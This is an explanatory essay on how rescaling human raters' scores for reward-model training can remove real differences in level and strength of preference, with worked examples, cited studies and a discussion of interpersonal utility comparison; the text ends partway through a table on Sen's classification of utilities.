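# Whether normalizing rater scales erases genuine differences in preference

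## What a low score can mean

Companies that build language models pay people to judge the models' responses, often by giving each one a score, say from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent). The scores help train a reward model, which learns to assign a numerical value to any response. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But a generous rater and a harsh one can give different scores to equally good responses. One remedy is normalization, which rescales each rater's scores using only statistics of those scores, by subtracting the rater's average and often dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This treats a low average as a quirk of the rater, although it could also reflect the rater's opinion of the responses.

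Suppose Ana and Ben score the same twenty news summaries on the 1–7 scale. They rank the summaries in almost the same order, but Ben's scores are about two points lower than Ana's, so he usually gives a 4 to a summary she gives a 6.

Ben may like a summary as much as Ana does but use the numbers differently, writing 4 where she writes 6, perhaps because he went to a school where nobody got full marks. Or he may apply a stricter standard, seeing the same merits and faults as Ana but wanting more before he calls a summary good. Or he may like the summaries less, because he finds them flat or because they leave out something that matters to him but not to her.

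In each case, Ben gives the same twenty scores and has the same severity, which here means a tendency to score lower than others on the same responses, whatever the cause. The cases differ in his evaluation (what he thinks of a summary) and in his scale use (how he turns that evaluation into a score).

Real rating data contain people like Ben. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI project, in which 15 trained raters used 1–7 scales for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Their statistical model estimates a quality for each summary and a severity for each rater. Most raters came out near the middle, three were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. Adjusting for severity changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries.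 A model called T5 led the other models on raw averages, but two models trained with human feedback overtook it after adjustment. The new ranking is tentative, since many summaries had only one rater and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the work as a proof of concept. Their premise matters more here than the ranking. They class severity as error, a harshness "independent of the quality of the response", and their model does not distinguish a harsh rater from one who scores low because he thinks the summaries are poor.

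A low score may reflect what survey researchers call a response style, which *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* defines as a preference for certain categories of a scale regardless of what the item is about. Four styles matter for rating AI responses. A lenient rater scores every response high, and a severe rater, in this narrow sense, scores every response low. A central rater stays in the middle, using only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, while an extreme rater uses the ends. Leniency and severity change a rater's level (the average score), while centrality and extremity change the spread (how far the scores are from that average).

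A response style is, by definition, a tendency to score in a certain way irrespective of what is being rated, so applying the label means ruling out other explanations for the scores. The scores alone can't do this, because a column of 4s looks the same whether the rater avoids the ends of every scale or found every response mediocre.

### A strict standard as habit and as value

Researchers usually think of rating as two steps. In *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data*, the respondent first forms an opinion and then maps it onto the scale, and response style is the shape of that mapping. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) use the same two steps to model safety ratings in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. One function converts the true seriousness of a violation into the rater's perception of it, which for members of the public reflects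 their lived experience. Another gives the probability of each score given that perception. If a rater gives low scores because they dislike the responses, the difference is clearly in the opinion, whereas using the numbers differently is part of the mapping. A stricter standard could belong to either step, which is why people argue about it.

Medical examiners have long argued about differences between strict examiners, called hawks, and lenient ones, called doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, had unusually clean data from a British clinical examination for physicians. Two examiners watch the same encounter and mark it independently, so any difference between their marks has to come from the examiners. Across 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks, differences in stringency made up about 12% of the systematic variance. These differences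 also persisted, with a correlation of about 0.6 between stringency in earlier and later sittings for the 157 examiners who had seen the most candidates.

That stability could reflect bias or conviction, since habits and convictions both last. *Validity of Three IRT Models* describes response styles as trait-like and stable over time, and so is a doctor's view of what a safe doctor must be able to do. McManus and colleagues say that the reasons for the differences are unclear. They mention a proposal to rename hawks "patient centred", because hawks aim to protect patients from incompetent doctors, and doves "candidate centred". *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* attributes hawkishness both to examiners' own perceptions of the required standard and to their personalities. In *Hawks, doves and ornithological aspirations*, a light-hearted essay,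 the medical educator Meldrum (2025) recalls examiners who are proud of the label. The hawks say they are maintaining standards, and the doves say that students aren't consultants. This evidence is anecdotal, but these examiners give reasons for their marks, which suggests conviction more than habit.

Adjusting every mark for stringency would have changed few results in the examination, passing 2.6% of candidates who had failed and failing 1.5% who had passed. Even if hawks are acting on principle, there is a good argument for the adjustment, since a candidate's career should not depend on which examiners they happen to get. That argument applies only partly to AI. Two summarizing systems do need a fair comparison, and neither should lose because Ben happened to rate it. But no one's career depends on a summary's score, and when a developer collects scores to learn what people want from a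 model, Ben's standard may be part of what the developer set out to learn.

What a low score means also depends on the instructions to raters. In the OpenAI project, the rubric for factual accuracy capped the score at 5 for any summary with even a small claim absent from the article. A rater who gives a 3 for one trivial slip has probably misread the rule. For overall quality, raters had to weigh the other dimensions along with any others they felt were important, so a rater who gives a low score there may be following the instructions correctly.

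Raters sometimes disagree morally about where a threshold should be. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) study ratings of hateful comments and define a severe rater as one with a higher threshold for hatefulness. Such a rater calls fewer comments hateful, so statistical severity can look like tolerance. Citizens and courts dispute how bad a remark must be before it counts as hate speech, and it would be odd to attribute every difference on that point to how raters use the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol also ask who sets the measurement scale.

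Philosophers of language have a version of this dispute. Barker, in *Negotiating Taste*, argues that calling a chili tasty constrains a vague standard for the word, as any use of an adjective of degree does. For Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, a quarrel over where to put such a standard can be a normative disagreement, about which of several competing concepts people should use. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, replies that negotiating the use of a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine evaluative dispute. Ben's case leaves room for both views. If he and Ana would send the same summaries to print, their difference over "good" looks like a difference about a word. If he would hold back half of what she would print, his strictness has consequences he stands behind, and calling it scale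 use gets him wrong. (Even this isn't airtight, because a person can be cautious about printing out of habit too.)

### How scores become rewards

Developers turn absolute scores into reward data in two main ways, and the choice decides how much of Ben's two points survives.

Developers can train the reward model to predict the score itself. For *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They trained the reward model by regression, penalizing the squared difference between its prediction and the human rating. This training treats a 4 for one prompt as a higher rating than a 2 for another. In one experiment, they then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a weighted sum of the predicted attributes.

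The team removed much of the disagreement before training began. When annotators' helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, the team added two annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed most. The vendor dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and a last filter discarded about 10% of the samples. Roughly half of all annotations never reached the dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can stem from subjectivity or individual preference as well as from misunderstanding the task, but the filters use only the size of the gap. That is a serious oversimplification if *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is right. It found that most disagreements in the preference datasets it examined came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in how a response is written, and it rejects the standard assumption that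 disagreement is simple noise.

The other way is to keep only comparisons. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), common practice is to train on rankings, and even an eight-point scale of how much better one response is than another is usually reduced to a binary signal. Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had scored. Because both scores in a pair come from one person, that person's severity cancels out, and Ben's 4 over 3 gives the model the same training signal as Ana's 6 over 5.

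Even when ratings are converted to pairs, the number of pairs a rater contributes can still depend on how widely they spread their scores. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) converted seven-point agreement ratings into pairs and discarded any pair with a gap of one point or less. Under that rule, a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 contributes only pairs of a 3 and a 5, while a rater who uses the extremes contributes many more.

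Reward models trained on pairs usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response *y* to response *y′*, for prompt *x*, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))

Any amount c(x) added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so the training data cannot determine it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a response with reward 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with reward 2 on another.

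### Order, level and strength

A person's scores might reflect several aspects of their opinion, and a normalization method can preserve one but lose another. Two people may disagree about which response is better (**order**). They may agree on the order but disagree about how good the responses are (**level**). Or they may disagree about how much the gap between two responses matters (**strength**).

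Choosing between responses to the same prompt requires only ranking them. If Ana and Ben rank the summaries the same way, they pick the same winner, even though their scores differ by two points. The usual tests of reward models also measure only ranking. RewardBench, a widely used test, checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so a model can do very well on it even if its threshold for "good enough" is arbitrary.

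The level of a score matters when someone applies an absolute cut-off, such as publishing only what scores above 5 or keeping the best 30% of a dataset for training. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took scores from six open reward models and subtracted from each the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This kept the order of responses within each prompt but made the top 30% across all prompts worse. Average human-rated helpfulness in that group fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0–4 scale, because the subtraction had removed information about which prompts had good answers at all. Subtracting each rater's average works the same way when raters score different batches. If Ana scored half the dataset and Ben gave lower scores to the other half, a cut-off on raw scores would keep mostly Ana's half. Subtracting each rater's average first would keep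 roughly equal shares, which is an improvement if Ben is habitually strict but a mistake if his half really was worse.

Language models that mark essays can differ widely in severity even when their marks correlate about equally well with human marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark Brazilian exam essays on a 0–1000 scale. All correlated with human marks at between .47 and .56, but their average severities spanned 219 points. Such differences matter a great deal when there is a pass mark. In the worst case, 56% of essays wrongly failed, and adjusting the models' marks to a sample of human-marked essays reduced that figure to 10%. Adjusting for severity made no statistically significant difference to how the models ranked by agreement with human markers.

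Strength of preference matters when a gain in one place means a loss in another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two language models and three prompts. One model wins on two prompts through small improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins on the third by correcting a dangerous medical error, worth 100. Counting wins picks the first model, even though the second is better overall. They prove that no training method that sees only comparisons can find the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences. They argue that ordinary rating scales don't measure strength of preference either, because a 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1. They instead ask people how much they would pay for the better response.

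Whitfill and Slocum consider only the developer's preference. The trade-off is harder with two people. Suppose Ana slightly prefers short answers and Ben badly needs long ones. If we know only which kind each prefers, their preferences count equally. Giving Ben his way could be justified only by an interpersonal comparison, a claim that his preference is stronger than hers. Yet Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's responses by that labeler's standard deviation to put people on a common scale. This also removes any real differences in how much people care about the quality of answers.

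Normalization preserves the order of each rater's scores but removes the rater's average, and with it any genuine difference in level between raters. If it also divides by the spread, it removes any genuine difference in how strongly raters feel. Whether this erases anything real depends on what a rater meant by low scores and on whether anyone intends to use the scores for more than picking a winner.

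## What scores alone reveal and what normalization removes

Ben's twenty scores fit several accounts of him, and even two thousand scores would not rule any of them out, as a few lines of algebra show.

### A model of one rater's scores

Write y_ij for the score that rater j gives response i, and u_ij for j's evaluation of it. The simplest useful model of scale use is a straight line:

y_ij = a_j + b_j·u_ij + noise

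The offset a_j moves all of a rater's scores up or down by the same amount. The slope b_j, which is always positive, stretches or squeezes them. Noise is whatever would make the same rater score the same response differently on another day.

The evaluation has parts of its own:

u_ij = q_i + d_j + g_ij

Here q_i is the quality that raters in general see in response i. Rater j's general liking, d_j, is how much j enjoys the responses overall. The remainder, g_ij, is j's taste pattern, meaning which responses j favours or disfavours relative to other raters. Each rater's g_ij values average zero over the responses, because any nonzero average would belong in d_j.

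Ben's two missing points could come from a marking habit, which belongs in a_j, or from a lower opinion of the summaries, which belongs in d_j. His stricter standard for "good" belongs in a_j if it affects only the number he writes, and in d_j if the summaries satisfy him less.

A straight line may be a reasonable simplification, even though rating scales have ends and most allow only whole numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, had about 3,350 online workers use a 0–100 slider for questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Response errors aside, each person's answers were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's. Two numbers per person, a "shifter" and a "stretcher" corresponding to a_j and b_j, were roughly enough to describe how people's use of the slider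 differed.

### Why more ratings do not help

Putting the two equations together gives

y_ij = (a_j + b_j·d_j) + b_j·(q_i + g_ij) + noise

Raising d_j by any amount c adds b_j·c to the first bracket, and lowering a_j by b_j·c subtracts it, so every score stays the same.

Suppose Ben's slope is 1 and Ana's offset and general liking are both 0. If Ben's offset is −2 and his general liking is 0, he likes the summaries as much as Ana does but scores them two points lower. If his offset is 0 and his general liking is −2, his scores reflect his opinion accurately, and he likes the summaries less than she does. Each summary would get the same score from Ben in both cases.

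The slope has the same problem. Multiplying all of a rater's evaluations by k and dividing the slope by k leaves b_j·u_ij unchanged. Someone who scores three responses 3, 4 and 5 may have mild opinions, one unit apart, and report them with a slope of 1, or may have strong opinions, three units apart, and report them cautiously, with a slope of one third.

Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable, meaning that different values predict exactly the same data. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise, so a developer could eventually estimate the sum a_j + b_j·d_j very precisely, but still couldn't tell how much of it is a_j and how much is b_j·d_j. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because each new rater has an unknown offset and an unknown general liking. Replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve only adds ways for different opinions to produce the same scores.

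We can compare raters' slopes by how steeply their scores rise with shared quality, q_i, only if we assume they care equally about that quality. Suppose Ana's scores rise by two points where Ben's rise by one. Her slope may be twice his, or she may have the same slope and care twice as much about the merits they both see. (In the model, the extra caring goes into her taste pattern, which then rises with q_i.) Equal caring may be a sensible assumption in some settings, but we can't check it from the scores.

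Software can report a severity for each rater because the statistician has added a convention that decides where zero lies. In *Calibration with confidence*, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) model an assessor's score as the true value of the object plus the assessor's bias plus noise. Adding a constant to every value and subtracting it from every bias leaves the modeled scores unchanged, so they require the biases to sum to zero. This doesn't separate an assessor's scoring habits from their opinions. The model has no term for how much an assessor likes the objects in general, so an assessor who dislikes most of them gets a large negative "bias". The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for rating data, also has a single severity term for each rater.

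*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) modeled people's scores for the quality of academic reviews, with an offset for how high or low each evaluator tended to score. The variance of these offsets was between 0.43 and 0.46 times the variance in the quality of the reviews, so the scores depended a good deal on who did the evaluating. The paper describes the offsets as miscalibration, which can make the finding sound firmer than it is, because an evaluator who had thought hard about reviewing and concluded that most of it is poor would also have added to their variance.

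*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* splits the variation in people's ratings of voices into several components, including how far participants differ in their average rating. The paper calls this component ambiguous, since some participants may find voices more attractive in general and others may just use higher numbers. It therefore counts only the variation in which voices each participant prefers as personal taste. This can only understate the amount of personal taste, so it is a conservative way to prove that such taste exists. But it isn't a conservative way to learn what people think, because it removes any genuine differences in general liking along with differences in how people use the scale.

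### Four formulas

Analysts who normalize make the choice without further evidence. The table gives the four common versions of normalization, with the mean, standard deviation (sd), minimum and maximum taken from rater j's own scores.

| Method | New score | What goes, besides habits of scale use | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | y_ij − mean_j | General liking, and the average quality of the responses j happened to see | Gaps between j's scores, in points |
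| Z-scoring | (y_ij − mean_j) / sd_j | All of that, and how widely j's evaluations vary | Relative gaps |
| Range scaling | (y_ij − min_j) / (max_j − min_j) | Much the same as z-scoring | Relative gaps |
| Ranking | Share of j's scores at or below y_ij | All of that, and the relative gaps | Order |

Ignoring noise, mean-centring turns the model into b_j·(q_i − q̄_j + g_ij), where q̄_j is the average quality of the responses that j rated. This removes the offset, as intended, but also removes d_j.

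Psychologists call this step ipsatization, and as *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* explains, it relates each answer to the person's own mean instead of the sample's. They disagree about whether to use it on surveys that ask people how important various values are in their lives. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* centres the ratings, on the ground that values guide behaviour through their relative importance within one person's system. If that is the question, a person's average is irrelevant and removing it costs nothing. *On being better than average in values* asks about absolute importance and so reports raw scores in the main text, with centred scores as a supplement. (Its results were much the same either way, so the choice doesn't always matter.)

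*Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* gives a reason to think that a person's average rating reflects more than how they use the scale, because people who rate all values as more important also tend to report higher well-being. But this evidence is weaker if people also report their well-being on a rating scale, since a habit of writing high numbers would produce the same correlation. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which people who gave higher answers to questions with the same right answer for everyone also gave higher answers about their own lives.

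Z-scoring goes a step further than centring. Noise aside, the standard deviation of a rater's scores is b_j times the standard deviation of the evaluations behind them. Dividing by it cancels the slope and leaves

(u_ij − ū_j) / sd(u_j)

where ū_j is the rater's average evaluation. No trace of scale use remains in this expression, which explains the method's appeal. But every rater now has a spread of exactly 1, including raters who cared a great deal and raters who could hardly tell the responses apart. Benjamin and colleagues put the general point in one line, that standardizing each person's answers "confounds scale-use heterogeneity with true response heterogeneity".

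AI researchers often describe normalization as simply removing bias. *QoNext* (2025) had more than 70 people rate the output of language models from 1 to 5, and z-scored the 15,768 ratings "to eliminate individual scaling bias". It then rescaled the z-scores to run from 1 to 5 again before averaging them. A 4 on the new scale shows only how an output compared with the others that the participant rated, though it looks like a rating the participant might have given. *ELQA* (2022), whose raters scored five candidate answers to each question about English, is more explicit that z-scores are relative. In that paper, a system's average z-score shows whether raters scored it higher or lower than the other outputs they saw.

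Z-scoring is also undefined for a rater who gives every response the same score, because the standard deviation is zero. Someone who honestly found all the responses equally bad either drops out of the data or gets a zero for every response.

Range scaling sends each rater's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1. Like z-scoring, it cancels offset and slope, but it depends only on those two scores, so one careless low score can compress the rater's other scores into the top of the scale. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies the formula to reward models instead of people to put their outputs on a common scale, then records which of two responses each model scores higher. The scaling doesn't affect these comparisons because it preserves the order of each model's scores.

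Ranking discards the most information because it keeps only the order of a rater's scores. A rater who scores three responses 1, 2 and 7 looks the same as one who scores them 5, 6 and 7. But ranking also removes any difference in scale use that preserves the order, not only linear ones. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which collected 1–5 scores for written critiques of image edits, used ranking instead of z-scoring because the scores were too lumpy to resemble a normal distribution. It replaced each score with its percentile among that annotator's scores, using midpoints for ties, then averaged the percentiles across annotators and converted the averages to values on a normal curve to train a reward model. It had first excluded one annotator for "severe structural bias" after monitoring annotators' score distributions, variance and agreement with one another. Exclusion removes all of an annotator's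 scores and may also erase genuine differences in preference, because an annotator with unusual opinions can have an unusual score distribution.

All four methods keep each rater's own order, but decisions usually rest on several people's scores together, and there normalization can change the outcome.

### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose a developer asks two groups, G and H, to rate three items for harm from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). The developer blocks an item if either group's mean rating reaches 3.

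| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group H | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group G | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both groups, centred on 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Using the raw ratings, the developer blocks the second and third items. Group H's ratings average 2 and group G's average 3. Centring both groups on 2.5 adds half a point to each of H's ratings and subtracts half a point from each of G's, which makes the two groups' ratings identical. The third item still reaches 3 and stays blocked, but the developer unblocks the second because it no longer reaches 3.

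If members of G just write a number one higher for the same harm, unblocking the second item is right, because the groups never disagreed about it and only G's habit had put it over the blocking threshold. If the items hurt members of G more, for instance because the items mock them, unblocking is wrong. G's 3 is then accurate, and the developer has exposed members of G to something they find seriously harmful.

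Even under the first explanation, the result depends on the developer's choice to centre both groups on 2.5. If the developer had centred them on G's average of 3, their adjusted ratings of the second item would both have been 3, and it would have stayed blocked. Centring on H's average of 2 would have unblocked it. The ratings can't be used to determine which target is right, so somebody has to decide whose use of the scale the threshold refers to.

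Centring also defeats the purpose of the rule. The developer wrote "either group" to catch cases where one group suffers more than the other. Centring gives both groups the same average, so the rule can still catch an item that one group finds unusually bad by its own standards, but it can't detect that one group suffers more overall.

### One strong opinion against three mild ones

Suppose four raters score three responses, P, Q and R. Dana scores them 7, 1 and 4, and each of the other three raters scores them 4, 5 and 3. Every rater's average is 4, so mean-centring would not change how the responses compare. Dana differs from the others only in spread and in taste pattern.

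| | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | 4.75 | 4.00 | 3.25 | P |
| Mean z-score | 0.31 | 0.61 | −0.92 | Q |
| Mean after range scaling | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.13 | Q |
| Mean rank (3 = best) | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | Q |

The z-scores come out this way because Dana's standard deviation is 2.45 and the others' is 0.82. Dividing by these numbers makes her three-point gaps equal to everyone else's one-point gaps. Her preference for P then counts the same as each of the other three raters' preference for Q.

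If Dana is an extreme rater, who writes 7 and 1 where the others would write 5 and 3, Q is the right answer. The raw average had given her three times the influence of anyone else because of how she uses a scale. But suppose the responses are advice about living with an illness that only Dana has, and she cares three times as much about the difference as the others do. Then the raw average is right. P gains more for her than it costs the other three, and z-scoring has thrown away the reason. (Someone might still pick Q on the ground that every rater should count equally, which is a moral reason that holds however strongly she feels.)

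If we take the other three raters' scores at face value, P sits at their average and Q one unit above it. If P is s units above Dana's own average and Q is s units below it, P's total is s and Q's is 3 − s, so P wins when s is greater than 1.5. The choice therefore depends on whether Dana cares more than one and a half times as much as each of the others, and her scores are compatible with any ratio.

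### When everyone rates everything

If every rater scores every response, differences in how high raters score overall don't change the ranking. Each response's average includes the same offsets, which cancel when you subtract one average from another.

Large differences in how harshly raters score don't always affect the results. In the experiment reported in *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 three-person teams wrote product proposals with access to a language model at different stages of the work. Four raters with experience in innovation or industrial design scored the proposals. The harshest rater gave an average of 3.05 and the most generous 5.36, on a composite built mostly from seven-point ratings. Huang and colleagues estimated each rater's severity and found that adjusting for it left the teams' scores unchanged, because every rater had scored every submission.

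The general liking d_j cancels in the same way. The rater who averaged 3.05 may have been a habitually harsh scorer or may have thought the proposals were dreadful. The design doesn't show which, but the ranking of the teams is the same either way. The difference would matter if there were an absolute cut-off, such as funding every proposal that averaged 5 or more.

The severity differences had a large effect on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that counts differences in raters' averages as disagreement. Alpha was close to zero for these four raters, about what one would expect if they had scored at random. Yet their scores for the teams correlated at between 0.35 and 0.55, which is modest agreement. A developer who looked only at alpha might have thrown out usable ratings.

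Differences in spread remain even in a complete design. The harshest rater's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24, against 0.74 for the rater with the narrowest spread, so the harshest rater's typical difference of opinion counted about 1.7 times as much in the average. Whether that is fair depends on the same unknown as in Dana's case. The unequal spread doesn't seem to have driven the main result, that teams did better with the model available while they searched for ideas than while they selected them. Each rater's scores, taken alone, differed in that direction, and the difference remained when Huang and colleagues dropped any one of the four raters.

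### When raters see different items

Complete designs are expensive, and most large collections of ratings are incomplete. WMT, an annual machine-translation evaluation, is typical. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), people score translations from 0 to 100 but rate only some of each system's documents, and the selection differs between systems. The organizers publish both raw averages and averages of z-scores.

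Raters' offsets no longer cancel in such data. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that a system's rating rises if most of its translations happen to go to a lenient rater.

MacKay and colleagues warn that mean-centring can put responses in the wrong order if one rater's batch really was better. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same opinions and use the scale the same way. Ana happens to get responses worth 6, 5 and 4, and Ben gets responses worth 4, 3 and 2. Their raw scores are exactly right. After centring, Ana's 4 becomes −1 and Ben's 3 becomes 0, so the worse response ranks above the better one.

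The correction is also noisy when each person rates only a few items. If a rater's scores typically vary by two points, the average of three scores will often be more than a point off, and subtracting it adds that error to every score. If each person rates only one item, centring turns every score into zero. John Langford, a program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, reported: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Noise from having few ratings per reviewer may be part of the reason.

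A better remedy is to have raters score some of the same responses. If Ana and Ben do, the gap between their scores on those responses shows how much of the difference between their averages comes from the raters and how much from the batches. MacKay and colleagues use this overlap to estimate every object's value and every rater's bias together. This is calibration, not normalization, because it draws on other people's scores. Not every pair of raters has to share an object. If Ana overlaps with Ben and Ben with Carla, the method can compare Ana with Carla through Ben. But if the raters fall into two sets with no object in common, one can add a constant to all the values in one set, subtract it from the biases there, and fit the data equally well. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) derives a different condition on who must review what when scale use is more complicated than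 an offset, which it calls double connectivity.

When the assumptions hold, overlap helps considerably. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors and 3,000 objects on a 0–100 scale, numbers they took from one subject panel in a British research assessment. With two assessors per object, the plain average missed the true value by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per object with plain averaging, but only two or three with the additive model that allows for bias. Weighting scores by the assessors' confidence in them reduced the error by about another point. In the simulation, however, the differences between assessors were known to be biases, because the program had drawn them at random and added them to true values. With people, overlap can show that Ben scores the same responses lower than Ana does, and by how much, but not whether he likes them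 less.

Riley and colleagues recommend arranging the work so that less correction is needed. They resampled nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to imitate many small studies and test which designs would rank translation systems the same way if repeated. They strongly recommend giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater. This deals with leniency and part of the taste pattern, such as a rater's strictness about style in one field. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains appeared in studies that didn't follow their other advice.

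Riley and colleagues also tested a correction that gives more weight to raters who find more errors. In their data, raters mark errors in a translation and a formula converts the errors into a score, so a rater who marks many errors looks harsh. The correction is based on the hypothesis that severity is partly a sign of skill, since experts may mark more errors because they notice more, and most of the errors they mark are real. Marking more errors than other raters can therefore justify scaling a rater down or up, depending on what one already believes about why they marked more.

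### Scores that follow no formula

All these corrections assume something about how reviewers use the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, ask what scores can still reveal if one assumes almost nothing about this. In their model, each item has a true value, and each reviewer's score can be any increasing function of it, even one chosen by an adversary. Many researchers had thought that scores then give no more information than the rankings they imply.

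The basic case has two items and two reviewers, each randomly assigned a different item to score. Neither reviewer compares the items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than chance. Picking the item with the higher score can also do no better than chance. Suppose the items' values lie between 0 and 1, a strict reviewer reports the value itself, and a generous one reports the value plus 1. The generous reviewer's item always gets the higher score, and half the time it is the worse item. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat chance.

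A rule that itself uses chance is guaranteed to beat it. Let D be the gap between the two scores. The rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w(D)) / 2

where w is any increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, for example w(D) = D/(1 + D). It leans towards the higher score, and leans harder when the gap is wide.

For example, suppose the same two reviewers score items worth 0.8 and 0.2. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the gap of 1.6 leads the rule to pick the better item with probability 0.81. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the better item scores 0.8 and the worse one 1.2. The higher score is now misleading, but the gap is only 0.4, so the rule still picks the better item with probability 0.36. The two probabilities average about 0.58. The same thing happens with any two increasing scoring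 functions. Each reviewer would score the better item higher than the worse one, so a misleading gap is always smaller than the gap they would have produced with the items swapped.

Wang and Shah show that choosing the item with the higher mean or median score can do no better than chance, however many reviewers score each item, because each new reviewer adds another unknown function. One reviewer with a large enough offset can decide every comparison of means. They extend their own rule to larger panels by taking a majority vote over pairs of reviewers, and to ranking many items when each reviewer scores two. For the ranking problem, they prove that if all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, their method recovers the exact ranking more often than any method that uses only the order of the scores. Converting scores to ranks as a precaution therefore discards usable information, even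 when nobody knows anything about how the raters use the scale.

The theorem doesn't establish how much information normalization discards. It guarantees an advantage over chance, but Wang and Shah leave the size of that advantage as an open problem. In a small simulation, they compared a case where both reviewers reported true values with one where a reviewer added 1 to every score. Picking the higher score was always right in the first case and no better than a coin flip in the second. Their rule, at the setting that did best in the second case, was right about 62% of the time in the first and 55% in the second. Anyone with good reason to think that raters use the scale alike would do better to rely on the raw scores.

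For reward learning, the more important limit is the model's assumption that each item has a single true value. A general dislike like Ben's fits the model, because a reviewer who thinks less of everything still reports an increasing function of the true value. But his dislike then counts as miscalibration, and the rule estimates which item is better without estimating what he thinks of either. A difference in taste that reverses the order of two items doesn't fit. If Dana prefers P to Q and the other three prefer Q to P, no set of increasing functions of one shared value can produce their scores. Wang and Shah list subjectivity among the open problems to be solved jointly with miscalibration.

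## Whether strength of preference can be compared between people

Dana's scores of 7, 1 and 4 could mean that she cares more about the choice than the other raters do, or just that she writes more extreme numbers. Better evidence might show which explanation is right, but only if it makes sense to say that one person cares more than another. Economists and philosophers have disagreed about that for most of a century.

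The best-known denial comes from the economist Lionel Robbins. In *The Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because each extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds they have. He accepted the premise about each individual, but denied that it shows how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

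If two observers disagree about whether A prefers tea to coffee, they can ask A, or offer both drinks and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, A and B may each claim to get more. Robbins thought that no further test could decide between them, since testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

Robbins knew that people make such comparisons every day, but he regarded them as conventions. Western democracies assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He was happy with that convention and thought societies without it would be unstable. But he thought nobody could disprove a man's claim that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction as others from the same income. In a later comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal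 Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Most economists came to accept his position, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

Robbins's claim is stronger than the algebra of scale use, which establishes only that scores can't separate a strong preference from a steep slope. If he is right, no evidence of any kind could show that Dana cares three times as much as the other raters, and anyone who averages their scores is following a convention.

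### What has to be comparable

Economists call a number that represents how much a person prefers something a utility. Evaluations play this role in the model of a rater's scores. Utilities are partly arbitrary, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen classified utilities by which changes to the numbers should leave a group's choice unchanged. In the table, α is any number and β is any positive number. A subscript *j* means that the number can differ from person to person.

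| Utilities | Changes that should make no difference | What one can compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function, different for each person | Nothing |
| Cardinal, without comparison | u_j becomes α_j + β_j·u_j | Nothing |
| Cardinal, unit-comparable | u_j becomes α_j + β·u_j | Gains and losses |
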